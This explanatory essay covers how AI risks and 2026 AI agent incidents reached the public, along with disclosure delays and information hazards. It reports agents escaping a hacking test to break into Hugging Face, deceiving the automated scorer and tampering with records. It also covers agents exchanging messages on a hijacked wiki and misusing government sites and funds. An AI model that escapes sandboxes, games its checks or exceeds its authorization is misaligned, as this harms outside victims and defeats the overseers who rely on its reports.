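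The public cannot settle this dispute. OpenAI may be unable to prove its accusation without publishing the information it wants to protect, but this also makes it easy for the company to accuse people without having the claim tested. The researchers have reputations to defend, and Korbak says he received nothing in writing. Whichever account is true, an employee who watches colleagues leave without a clear public explanation may decide that talking to outsiders is too dangerous. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act might have covered Korbak's complaints to his managers, but probably not conversations with METR, which is neither his employer nor part of the government.

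### Which risks make the news

Leaks and dismissals are a small part of what people read about AI. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined everyday English-language coverage from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o summarized the harms described in each article and sorted them into seven kinds of risk. Its sorting agreed closely with the researchers' own on a sample of 300 harms.

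The researchers found harms in 12,385 articles. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. The share covering misuse by malicious people ranged from 31.1% in the United States to 38.6% in Australia. Failures of AI systems, which include dangerous capabilities, appeared in no more than about a fifth of any country's articles. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use received the least coverage, at 9.3% overall, although households can do more about these risks than about the others.

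For American outlets, the researchers also compared political leanings, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check.

| Kind of risk | Share of articles in left-wing outlets | Share in right-wing outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by malicious people | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

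The figures don't show how differently the two sides described the same kind of risk. Right-wing outlets wrote about governments using AI to push a leftist agenda, while left-wing outlets worried about AI spreading far-right conspiracy theories. The right-wing share is also based on fewer than 500 articles, because most of the American sample came from outlets nearer the centre.

The same researchers covered 27 countries in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). About half of the 16,312 articles that described harms mentioned societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception. Only 7.2% mentioned existential risks, a category that includes human extinction and loss of control over AI. Right-wing outlets mentioned these more often than left-wing ones (9.1% against 6.8%). The model sorted harms much less accurately this time, so the researchers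 reported only six categories in which it identified at least 70% of the cases.

In both studies, everyday harms dominate the coverage, but the studies share authors, a news database and a period, so neither independently confirms the other. Both also end well before the agent incidents of 2026. Still, they suggest that until late 2024 a reader of free English-language news heard much more about jobs and fake content than about loss of control.

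### Where coverage fails and how to notice

Many AI stories rely on comments from companies. In *Perceptions of AI*, Sanchis (2026) examined 6,006 articles from 500 leading outlets in the first half of 2026. Chief executives made up almost half of the commentators and generated the most positive coverage. Sanchis works for CARMA, a commercial media-analysis firm, and writes for public relations staff. Her sample covers all kinds of AI news, including business stories, where chief executives are obvious people to quote, so their share may be lower in stories about danger.

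Readers can spot this problem by listing the people quoted in an article and crossing out anyone who works for the company. If no one remains, the article has given readers little beyond the company's view. Readers can also check what the remaining people sell. One critic in the Times story is chief technology officer of an AI security firm. He may be right about OpenAI's security, but his firm benefits when companies worry about theirs.

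Coverage also follows events. The two OpenAI employees raised their alarm months before the break-in, but the public didn't read about it until more than two months after the break-in. The Times may not have had the emails any earlier. Even so, it is much easier to persuade an editor to run a story about a monitoring complaint once something has gone wrong. The amount of coverage is therefore not a reliable sign of whether the danger has grown or passed. Readers can compare the date of the events with the date of publication, and check a month later whether the outlet has returned to the subject.

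A claim can look well established because many outlets repeat it. Indian, British and American media covered the OpenAI dismissals, but most of the evidence consisted of statements by OpenAI and the three researchers. Readers can check a claim by following phrases such as "first reported by" back to the original report and counting the first-hand sources, whether people or documents. Anonymous sources have some value, but "people familiar with the matter" may all belong to one group of friends.

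The Times and the Journal have paywalls, so many people often learn of their findings from free versions in other outlets. DT Next carried the company's response as well as the accusation. Common Dreams summarized the Journal's story, including OpenAI's statement, and added critics' reactions. Readers of a free summary should check whether it includes the company's response and separates the original reporting from what the second outlet added.

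Paywalls also limit what researchers can learn about the news. In their six-country study, Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they wanted because the rest were missing or behind paywalls and sign-up pages. Readers can therefore learn little from the study about subscription newspapers, which do much of the expensive investigative work.

### Whether warnings are marketing

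Some critics dismiss warnings about AI as advertising. A chief executive who says his product could threaten humanity is also telling investors it is extremely powerful. If reporters repeat the warning without checking it, they may help him raise money.

The fullest reply to the charge that AI leaders are fear-mongering comes from people who want the companies to stop. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a book whose authors expect superhuman AI to kill everyone. It argues that a profitable warning can still be true, because a speaker's motive doesn't affect how a machine would behave. It adds that researchers with no corporate incentive, including the book's authors, gave similar warnings before the companies existed.

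They also argue that companies often play down the danger. In 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When he addressed Congress in 2023, he listed concerns such as privacy and disinformation, but not that threat.

The reply shows that AI companies' profiting from fear does not prove AI is safe, but it does not make a chief executive's warning good evidence. Most readers cannot assess the technical arguments themselves, so they have to decide whom to believe, and motives can help a little with that. Readers have little reason to accept a company's claim that its new model is frighteningly capable if it does not let outsiders test the model. Private warnings are much harder to dismiss as marketing. The two OpenAI employees were writing to their bosses, and their warnings made the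 company look careless.

### Who pays for AI journalism

Subscribers and advertisers pay for most AI reporting. Some outlets, including Common Dreams, rely on donations. Common Dreams refuses corporate advertising and has no paywall. Charities pay for some specialist reporting. Even without a corporate sponsor, an outlet can have donors who care what its coverage says. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which funds reporters' fellowships, has received money from donors who also support AI safety research.

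AI companies pay news organizations too. The Associated Press agreed in 2023 to license part of its archive to OpenAI, and News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, made a larger licensing deal with the company in 2024. The Times has the opposite interest because it is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, which both companies deny. It disclosed the lawsuit in its story about the ignored warnings.

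Allaham and colleagues describe journalists as "structurally independent", in contrast to companies that report on themselves. Journalists do have editorial independence, since OpenAI cannot order a newspaper to drop a story, but they are less independent financially. The Journal broke the news of the dismissals despite its owner's deal with OpenAI. However, a licensing deal or a lawsuit could influence which stories a newsroom pursues without anyone giving an order, and outsiders cannot see which stories it never pursued.

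The press's independence therefore comes partly from having many outlets with different financial interests. If the Times, which is suing OpenAI, and the Journal, whose owner has sold OpenAI a licence, each confirm a fact from their own sources, those interests are unlikely to explain why they agree. When only one has the story, readers should look for a disclosure of its financial ties and give more weight to the documents than to the framing.

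## The AI agent incidents of 2026: who told the public, and how late

An agent incident occurs when an AI agent acts on outside systems without authorization. In 2026 the public learned of many such incidents, most of which happened while companies were training or testing their models.

The table shows the number of days from the start of each event to the first public account of it, even if that account was wrong or incomplete. Where only the month or week is available, the table shows a range. OpenAI's lists include some misbehaviour that never involved an outside system, such as agents hiding mistakes from users.

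| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Who told the public first | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (OpenAI's role: 21 July) | Hugging Face, the victim | 5 (OpenAI's role: 10) |
| UK AI Security Institute's own test runs | 25–28 July | Unknown | About 4 August | The institute | About 10 |
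| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unknown | Unknown (government told on 10 September) | Unknown | Unknown (84 until the government was told) |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic | 91–120 for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth breach | Unknown | Unknown | About 9 September | Anthropic | Unknown |
| OpenAI's six incidents | From October 2025 | 25 May to 9 August | 16 September | OpenAI | 320–350 for the earliest |
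| OpenAI agents probe US government websites | Summer | Unknown | By 25 September | OpenAI | Unknown |
| Anthropic models misuse government websites | Unknown | Unknown | October | Anthropic | Unknown |
| Four more OpenAI incidents | June | August or September for three of them | 12–16 October | OpenAI | 104–137 |
| OpenAI's automated grader files false reports | 6 October | Unknown | By 16 October | OpenAI | 10 at most |
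| Meta's incident | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | From May | Weeks before the public | 4 September | Outside researchers, reported by Reuters | 96–126 |
| Attack on a software service, traced to OpenAI agents | May | Unknown | 11 September | Outside researchers | 103–133 |
| Google's test | May | Unknown | About 19 September | The Wall Street Journal | About 111–141 |

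### How the delays compare

Hugging Face, the victim, was the quickest to tell the public. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared five days after the break-in began and advised users to replace their access tokens. The public therefore heard of the attack four days before OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible. Victims have good reasons to disclose quickly, since they can see the damage and their customers may be in danger.

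The UK AI Security Institute took about ten days to report on tests it had run itself. It did not have to wait for a company to tell it what had happened. By contrast, the Australian government did not hear about the incident involving the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, until 84 days after it happened. The government could not have warned anyone sooner unless its own staff had noticed something.

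The shortest delay before a developer told the public was at most ten days, and the longest was most of a year. Anthropic disclosed its three breaches on 30 July, and Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that Anthropic and a testing partner, Irregular, had accidentally left the test systems connected to the internet.

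In September, outside researchers and the press revealed three events from May. In the German case, the best documented of the three, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI's agents had been using the site to exchange messages. The company admitted the next day that it had not told the public. Its leaders had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

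Researchers and reporters can be the first to disclose an event only when the developer has missed it or kept quiet about it, so their cases are bound to be old, and it would be unfair to conclude that they are slow. Nothing in the record suggests that OpenAI would have disclosed the wiki posts in September if the researchers had not.

### Failing to notice and failing to tell

Some of these delays happened because a developer had not noticed what its agents did, and others because it knew but did not disclose it. One of OpenAI's six September cases involved both. A model working on a question about lakes had the right answer but needed a web page to cite, so it put a file on the internet and cited that. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) dates uploads of this kind to October 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI discovered the behaviour on 25 May, according to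 Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. OpenAI therefore took at least 206 days from the earliest upload to notice the behaviour, and another 114 days to disclose it.

Financial Express gives 9 July and 9 August as the other discovery dates, so OpenAI had known of those cases for 69 and 38 days when it disclosed them. It could have told the public sooner, whatever its reasons for waiting.

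In the October disclosures, late detection was a bigger problem than late disclosure. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 26 June a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI found out in September, at least 67 days later, and published the case in mid-October. No reporting deadline or leak could have revealed the case before OpenAI noticed it.

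Better monitoring can shorten this part of the delay. Victims and researchers can also shorten it by looking for traces on the open internet, but only if an agent leaves some.

### Why the comparison is weak

Only one victim and one government body were clearly the first to disclose an incident, so a single slow case could reverse the ranking. The incidents also differ greatly in kind, and a victim is much more likely to notice an attack by hundreds of agents than a citation invented by a model.

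The worst gap in the table is the incidents that nobody has disclosed. If an agent broke into a company's systems in September and this only comes to light next spring, it will add a delay of about 200 days that the table doesn't include today. The true delays are therefore probably longer than the table shows.

The sample also makes candid companies look worse. OpenAI accounts for half the rows partly because it publishes a list of incidents, which had 19 entries by mid-October. A company that had as many incidents and published none would not appear at all. In WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, a firm that works on securing advanced AI, says recent incidents show that developers are not investigating thoroughly or reporting honestly.

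Some events may appear twice because companies often withhold the name of the site their agents reached. The table shows only that several developers took months to disclose events on their own systems, and that in at least one case a developer was the last to understand what its agents had done.

### How the Hugging Face story changed

In its notice of 16 July, Hugging Face correctly reported that an AI agent had carried out the attack from start to finish, but the company did not know which model was involved. It thought the attacker might have tricked a commercial model into helping or used a freely available one without restrictions. Either explanation would have led readers to assume that a criminal was behind the attack. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the case as a shift from hackers using AI to AI leading the attack.

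OpenAI (2026) corrected the earlier account on 21 July, saying that nobody had ordered the attack. The company had been measuring its models' hacking skills with a test called ExploitGym, with some safeguards turned off, and the models had got out of the test environment. According to OpenAI, the models were trying to get the solutions to the test.

The statement also said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. This was accurate but flattering, because Hugging Face had caught the intruders and told the public three days before an internal alert started OpenAI's investigation on 19 July. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August shows that the company had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI realized what had happened when the two companies found that they were investigating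 the same stolen credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) had dated the first contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in early August.

On 28 July, OpenAI said it had never meant to release one of the models, though it had earlier described that model as "pre-release", which suggested that customers would get it. It also disclosed that the agents had used accounts on four other services. At about the same time, Hugging Face published its own detailed account. One of its engineers told Fortune (2026) that the agent was not trying to break things and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

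The August report changed the story most, because it showed that OpenAI had missed several chances to stop the agents:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test and decided that they did not need to stop it.
- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They repaired it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

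Four days later, the agents began breaking into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July alarm did not know about the message board or understand its importance. By the end of August, the attack looked more like the result of a failure to connect warnings that different people already had, though in July the public could have taken it for a surprise.

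Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents and about 70,000 messages on the message board, and found that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). According to OpenAI's own report, the agents also ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private collections of the company's software.

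The two nonprofits also corrected the account of the agents' motive. The agents had already worked out how to produce answers without solving the problems. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make their answers pass as honest, and they tampered with records of what they had done. This is more worrying than looking up answers, because the agents were trying to deceive the system that checked them. OpenAI's August post adds that the scorer never made the check the agents expected, so the attack did not raise their scores.

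The accounts still do not fully match. The same OpenAI post calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, while METR and Redwood mainly emphasize fooling the scorer. They also found that motives varied between agents and were sometimes unclear. A reporter can safely write simply that the agents "wanted to cheat."

METR and Redwood's review was also limited, because OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That excluded 19 July, when agents gained control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. WYSO reports that OpenAI used no outside investigators for that part of the incident, although OpenAI says that CrowdStrike, a security company, helped check what had happened inside its network. Redwood's chief scientist half-jokingly called the review a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI to read the evidence. In its own report, OpenAI did not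 disclose the instructions it had given the agents.

Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes do not mean public reporting failed, but that changing a claim silently would. He is right about most of them. OpenAI dated its July updates and left the original statement in place, so readers could see what had changed. But it did not admit the missed warnings until late August, which is harder to excuse because some of its staff had seen them at the time.

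### Other accounts that grew

OpenAI said in its update of 28 July that it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. That may still be true, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean there was little else to report. Six weeks later, the wiki posts and the May attack on a software service had both become public.

OpenAI also said that its next model, Astra, had not been involved in the break-in. The August report supports this but adds that another internal model in the Astra family attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, during a separate test.

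Anthropic also reported more incidents over time. According to Hindustan Times, some of its researchers at first took the Hugging Face attack as proof that their company's approach was safer. After OpenAI's admission in July, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its own tests. It reported three breaches that month, a fourth in September, and in October several cases on federal, state and local government websites. In one case, according to RBC-Ukraine's account of Anthropic's report, a model sent a police force a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police treated the tip as spam. Another model tried to get official statistics without paying the required fee.

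Anthropic's first account was incomplete because the company had not yet read all the transcripts and because it withheld the agencies' names to avoid exposing them to further risk.

### The deadlines OpenAI set itself

OpenAI published rules for disclosing such cases on 16 September, after the wiki affair. Any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, take longer. Security and legal obligations can delay the details, but OpenAI may issue an early notice. An employee who is overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

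If these limits had run from the date of discovery, none of the six incidents published that day would have met them. The most recent discovery that Financial Express lists was on 9 August, more than 25 business days before publication.

Disclosure was faster in the 6 October case, when one of the models OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to file fraudulent reports. OpenAI had added the case to its public list by 16 October, at most eight business days later, so it met the 12-day limit and may have met the six-day one.

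The four June cases that OpenAI added in the same week are harder to judge. It had discovered some of them in August or September. Even if the 12-day limit ran only from the day the rules came out, it expired on 2 October for cases discovered in August. Cases discovered in September could have met it only if OpenAI found them in about the last week of the month, and none could have met the six-day limit.

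OpenAI may still have kept to its rules. In one of the four cases, an agent took 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission, and another case involved somebody else's cryptocurrency. Such cases probably belong on the slow track, which has no comparable deadline. OpenAI's promise is therefore weakest for incidents that affect outsiders, who would benefit most from a prompt warning. Readers could check whether the company keeps its promise if each report gave the date an employee flagged the case and the track it was put on.

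The rules are also voluntary. Forlini (2026) points out in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that OpenAI is still free to conceal a case. An analyst quoted in NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) called the process internal and voluntary but "a step in the right direction". Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that legislators should expand US transparency laws so that the public hears of the next incident, whichever company causes it.

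## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

OpenAI's disclosure rules let the company delay publishing the details of an incident for security reasons, and the state reporting laws contain similar exceptions. These exceptions exist because publishing true information can cause harm. Someone has to decide whether to publish each finding now or later.

### Four reasons for secrecy

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". One example is the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. A general idea can also be dangerous without any details, since a capable reader may work them out. Even public facts can become more dangerous when someone points to them, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because an attacker has many options and limited time to search them. Publishing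 a document may therefore be dangerous even if an official has removed the formulas or an editor knows that the information is already online.

People who withhold information often cite "security" when they mean one of four things. The most serious is that the details, such as working code for breaking into a system, would help an attacker. This reason usually stops applying once the weakness is fixed.

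A government may also need to protect its intelligence sources. Suppose it knows about a dangerous foreign model from an informant at the laboratory. Publishing that information might not help an attacker, but it could get the informant arrested. Officials can often state the conclusion and leave out how they reached it.

Trade secrecy protects a company from its rivals, so it can justify withholding a training method, but not the fact that a model broke into somebody else's server.

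Embarrassment is the weakest reason for withholding information. Bostrom lists it as a real hazard, since damage to a firm's reputation can cost billions, but facts that embarrass an agency or a company are often the ones voters need. He also cites a study of the US central bank's rate-setting committee, which found that members voiced less dissent once they knew that detailed transcripts would be published. That finding supports delaying publication of the record of a private discussion, but it doesn't justify hiding what went wrong.

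### A procedure and a worked example

A single report on an AI break-in could contain an unrepaired flaw, a tip from a foreign spy, a training method and an alarm that managers ignored. Anyone who treats the report as one secret will withhold too much. A better procedure has four steps:

1. Split the finding into a warning and its technical details. The warning covers what happened, who is at risk and what they can do. The details are whatever someone would need to repeat it.
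2. Ask who gains from each part: attackers, the people who can repair the weakness, commercial rivals or citizens.
3. Set a release date for anything held back, with a final deadline in case the repairs are late.
4. Name a person to review the decision, who must not be someone the information embarrasses.

The numbers in this example are invented. A government laboratory discovers how an AI agent can break into a widely used payroll program and privately tells the program's maker. Publishing the technical details that day would carry a 20% chance of enabling an attack that does 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 20 units. Repairs reach users at an even rate over 30 days, and the expected harm from publishing falls at the same rate. Each day of waiting therefore reduces it by 20 ÷ 30, or about 0.67 units. But each day of silence also does 0.3 units of harm, because users keep trusting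 a program they should be watching. Waiting is better until day 30, when the repairs are complete and further delay no longer makes publishing safer.

A general warning that the program has a serious flaw has only a 0.1% chance of enabling the attack. Each day of delay prevents about 0.003 units of harm but causes 0.3, so the warning should go out at once.

| Day of publication | Expected total cost for the detail | Expected total cost for the warning |
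|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.00 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 14.50 | 4.55 |
| 30 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 45 | 13.50 | 13.50 |

In the calculation, the full harm of silence is counted separately for each part of the information. In practice, an early warning prevents much of that harm, so withholding the details does less damage.

Several changes would reverse the decision on the detail. The laboratory should publish it at once if doing so had less than a 9% chance of enabling the attack, because waiting would then save less than the 0.3 units lost by the delay. The chance could easily be that low if attackers were likely to find the flaw anyway. The laboratory should also publish at once if repairs would take longer than about 67 days. If the maker refused to start repairs until the flaw was public, waiting would save nothing, so the same decision would follow. If repairs were uneven and removed 90% of the danger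 in the first ten days, the laboratory should publish on day 10, because waiting longer would save only 0.1 units a day.

The assumptions would have to change much more to reverse the decision to publish the warning. The chance that the warning enables an attack would have to exceed 9%, 90 times the assumed figure. This could happen if the general idea gave attackers most of what they needed. Withholding would also be better if it did almost no harm, for example because nobody could act on the warning.

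Nobody will know these numbers in a real case, but a reviewer who is unsure whether the chance of an attack is 15% or 25% can still decide by judging that it is probably above 9%.

### Three older disputes

Computer security has the most settled practice, known as coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw first tells those who can fix it, and tells the public after an agreed delay. This works because someone can send out a repair. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days, but only seven if attackers are already using the flaw, because secrecy then does little to protect users. In 2025 the team also began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire, while keeping the details of the flaw secret.

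No fix can protect people against a hydrogen bomb. In March 1979 the US government persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how the bomb works. Morland, who had no access to classified documents, had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews, partly to show that secrecy was keeping citizens out of the debate on nuclear weapons. The judge accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb faster. He also saw no reason why citizens needed the technical details to debate the policy.

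The procedure would support him on that last point, since Morland could have made his argument about secrecy without publishing the design. The injunction failed, however, because a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter that September from another amateur, Charles Hansen, containing much the same information, and the government dropped the case. Reports with sensitive weapons data had also been found on open library shelves at Los Alamos, the government's own weapons laboratory. The article therefore probably added less danger than the government claimed, and by suing, the government publicly confirmed that Morland was roughly right. Bostrom gives the similar example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

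The dispute over bird flu research was harder. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December, a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended publishing the general results without the details needed to repeat them. But health workers who monitored the virus in poultry might have needed to know which mutations to look for, and nobody had a working system for telling them privately. In March 2012, after reading revised papers, the board supported publishing both, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers were published by the end of June. The board's original plan to separate the general results from the details was sensible, but it depended on a private channel to the people who could use the details,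 and someone needed to build that channel before the emergency.

### The encryption warning of December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic recently faced a problem that resembles all three disputes. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects data on the internet. The companies said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, but they have published advice to move to newer encryption standards that do not share the weaknesses.

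The split was sensible, but the public received a muddled warning, as *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts. On Monday of that week, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect the government's secret networks, called for a faster move to quantum-resistant encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, it joined two other government bodies in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin fell sharply, cybersecurity shares rose sharply, and even experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was.

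The agencies could have avoided much of the confusion, without helping any attacker, by saying in their first announcement that their warning was unrelated to Anthropic's result. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported on Wednesday that it was unclear whether the agencies meant that result. A US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. The companies confirmed on Saturday that the discoveries were unrelated.

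Whether to name the weak encryption methods is harder to decide, because naming them would help operators repair their systems but also show attackers where to look. In its guidance, the NSA lists several methods for operators to remove, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, without saying that any of them has been broken. Operators can act on such a list even though attackers would still have to find out which of the methods are weak.

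The joint statement sets no date for releasing the details. American and British authorities aim to finish the upgrade by the start of 2031, according to WSOC-TV's *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses*, an Associated Press story. Under the invented numbers in the payroll example, publishing immediately would be better if repairs took four years, since each day of waiting would save only about 0.014 units. Publishing immediately would be reckless here, because the harm from an attack on encryption could easily exceed the roughly 2,200 units at which waiting becomes worthwhile, and the warning has already removed much of the harm of silence.

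Some of the danger will also remain after the repairs, because no upgrade can protect encrypted data that adversaries have already copied. The NSA says they are already collecting such data in the hope of reading it later. The companies and the government should therefore set a date for reviewing the decision, even if they cannot yet promise to publish.

### The White House's unpublished framework

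In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit major new models to the government 30 days before release. *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, an AFP story in The Standard, reports that officials met several large companies in early August to finalize the review process. It would cover only closed models, which developers keep under their own control. In Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, people familiar with the meeting say officials told the companies they would not publish the framework. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why.

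CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still secret more than a month later. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the records and sued, and the government gave it 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly".

Without an official reason, outsiders can only assess possible ones. Publishing the exact test questions might help a developer train a model to pass, or show a foreign government which cyber weapons American officials expect. Semafor's *View*, an opinion column, suggests that the reviews may give the government a head start in cyber operations, which any state would keep private. It also argues that there is probably little to hide yet, since nobody can certify a model as safe. Protecting trade secrets could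 justify withholding what companies submit.

None of this explains hiding the basic rules on which models qualify, which dangers officials look for and what happens when a model does badly. Drug regulators explain how they approve medicines. The White House has published dates for its separate accord with AI companies, under which the companies will hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters story carried by CNA. If officials can publish those commitments safely, they can probably also publish the outline of the testing framework.

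The secrecy also favours the companies that officials briefed. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies have read the rules, while officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Semafor reports a related industry concern that companies without a briefing may stay out of the voluntary reviews because they know too little about them. Citizens cannot see the rules either, and they cannot see the results because CAISSI has stopped publishing its assessments.

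### Senator Warner and Claude Mythos

Sometimes a politician with access to secrets decides alone what to disclose. At a hearing on 11 June 2026, Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued for compulsory testing of models before release. He said General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA, had told him that Anthropic's Mythos needed hours, not weeks, to get into "almost all of our classified systems".

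The Economist quoted him, and social media users turned the quotation into "NSA confirms a breach". Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, then said it would be a mistake to take the claim literally and that he should have added caveats. Joshi thought the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", though he seems to have been inferring this too.

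IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* describes the event as an authorized exercise in which testers attacked government networks to find weaknesses. Straight Arrow's account of the test relies on the International Business Times, so the two articles do not corroborate each other. The NSA has made no official statement. Readers therefore have a senator's account of what a general told him, which is stronger evidence than a rumour but much weaker than a test report.

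Warner had good reason to speak, because Congress cannot sensibly debate testing without knowing what tests have found. His statement contained no technical details, and Anthropic had already said that Mythos could find and exploit serious software flaws. But he left out facts people needed to judge how worried to be, such as how many systems the testers tried and whether they started from inside the networks. The NSA had a strong reason to keep the list of weak systems secret, but it did not need to stay completely silent. It could have confirmed that this was an authorized test without naming any system.

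### The agencies Anthropic did not name

When Anthropic reported in October that its models had misused government websites, it withheld the agencies' names to avoid putting their systems at further risk. That reason is good for some of the cases and poor for others. It is good for a case described by RBC-Ukraine, in which Mythos 5 was trying to work out where a photograph had been taken. The model found access tokens for a government property map and sent requests directly to the server. If Anthropic had named the agency, a copycat would have known where to try the same method.

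The model filled in a form open to anyone when it left the false murder tip, so naming the police force would have given attackers almost nothing. RBC-Ukraine's account identifies the force as the Philadelphia police anyway, and the State Department disclosed its own case. Anthropic could have decided case by case, naming an agency immediately if there was nothing to fix, and otherwise once the agency confirmed that it had fixed the weakness.

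### When rivals learn too much

Information can also make AI more dangerous without helping any attacker. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which teams cut back on safety because of what they know about each other.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins the race, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by choosing a lower safety level. The winner builds a safe AI with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* equals 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

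If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level, *s*. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/*n*, because it wins one time in *n* and then faces the extra risk. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose full safety.

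If every capability is public, the leader looks at the runner-up. It chooses just enough risk to make overtaking unattractive, which means a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, again up to a maximum of 1. A team with a narrow lead therefore takes large risks. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity and range of capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
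|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both rows, but AI companies cannot return to it because they constantly test their own models. They can realistically choose only whether to keep the results private or share them. Sharing is more dangerous than keeping results private in the first row, but safer in the second, where the teams are less hostile and capability matters less.

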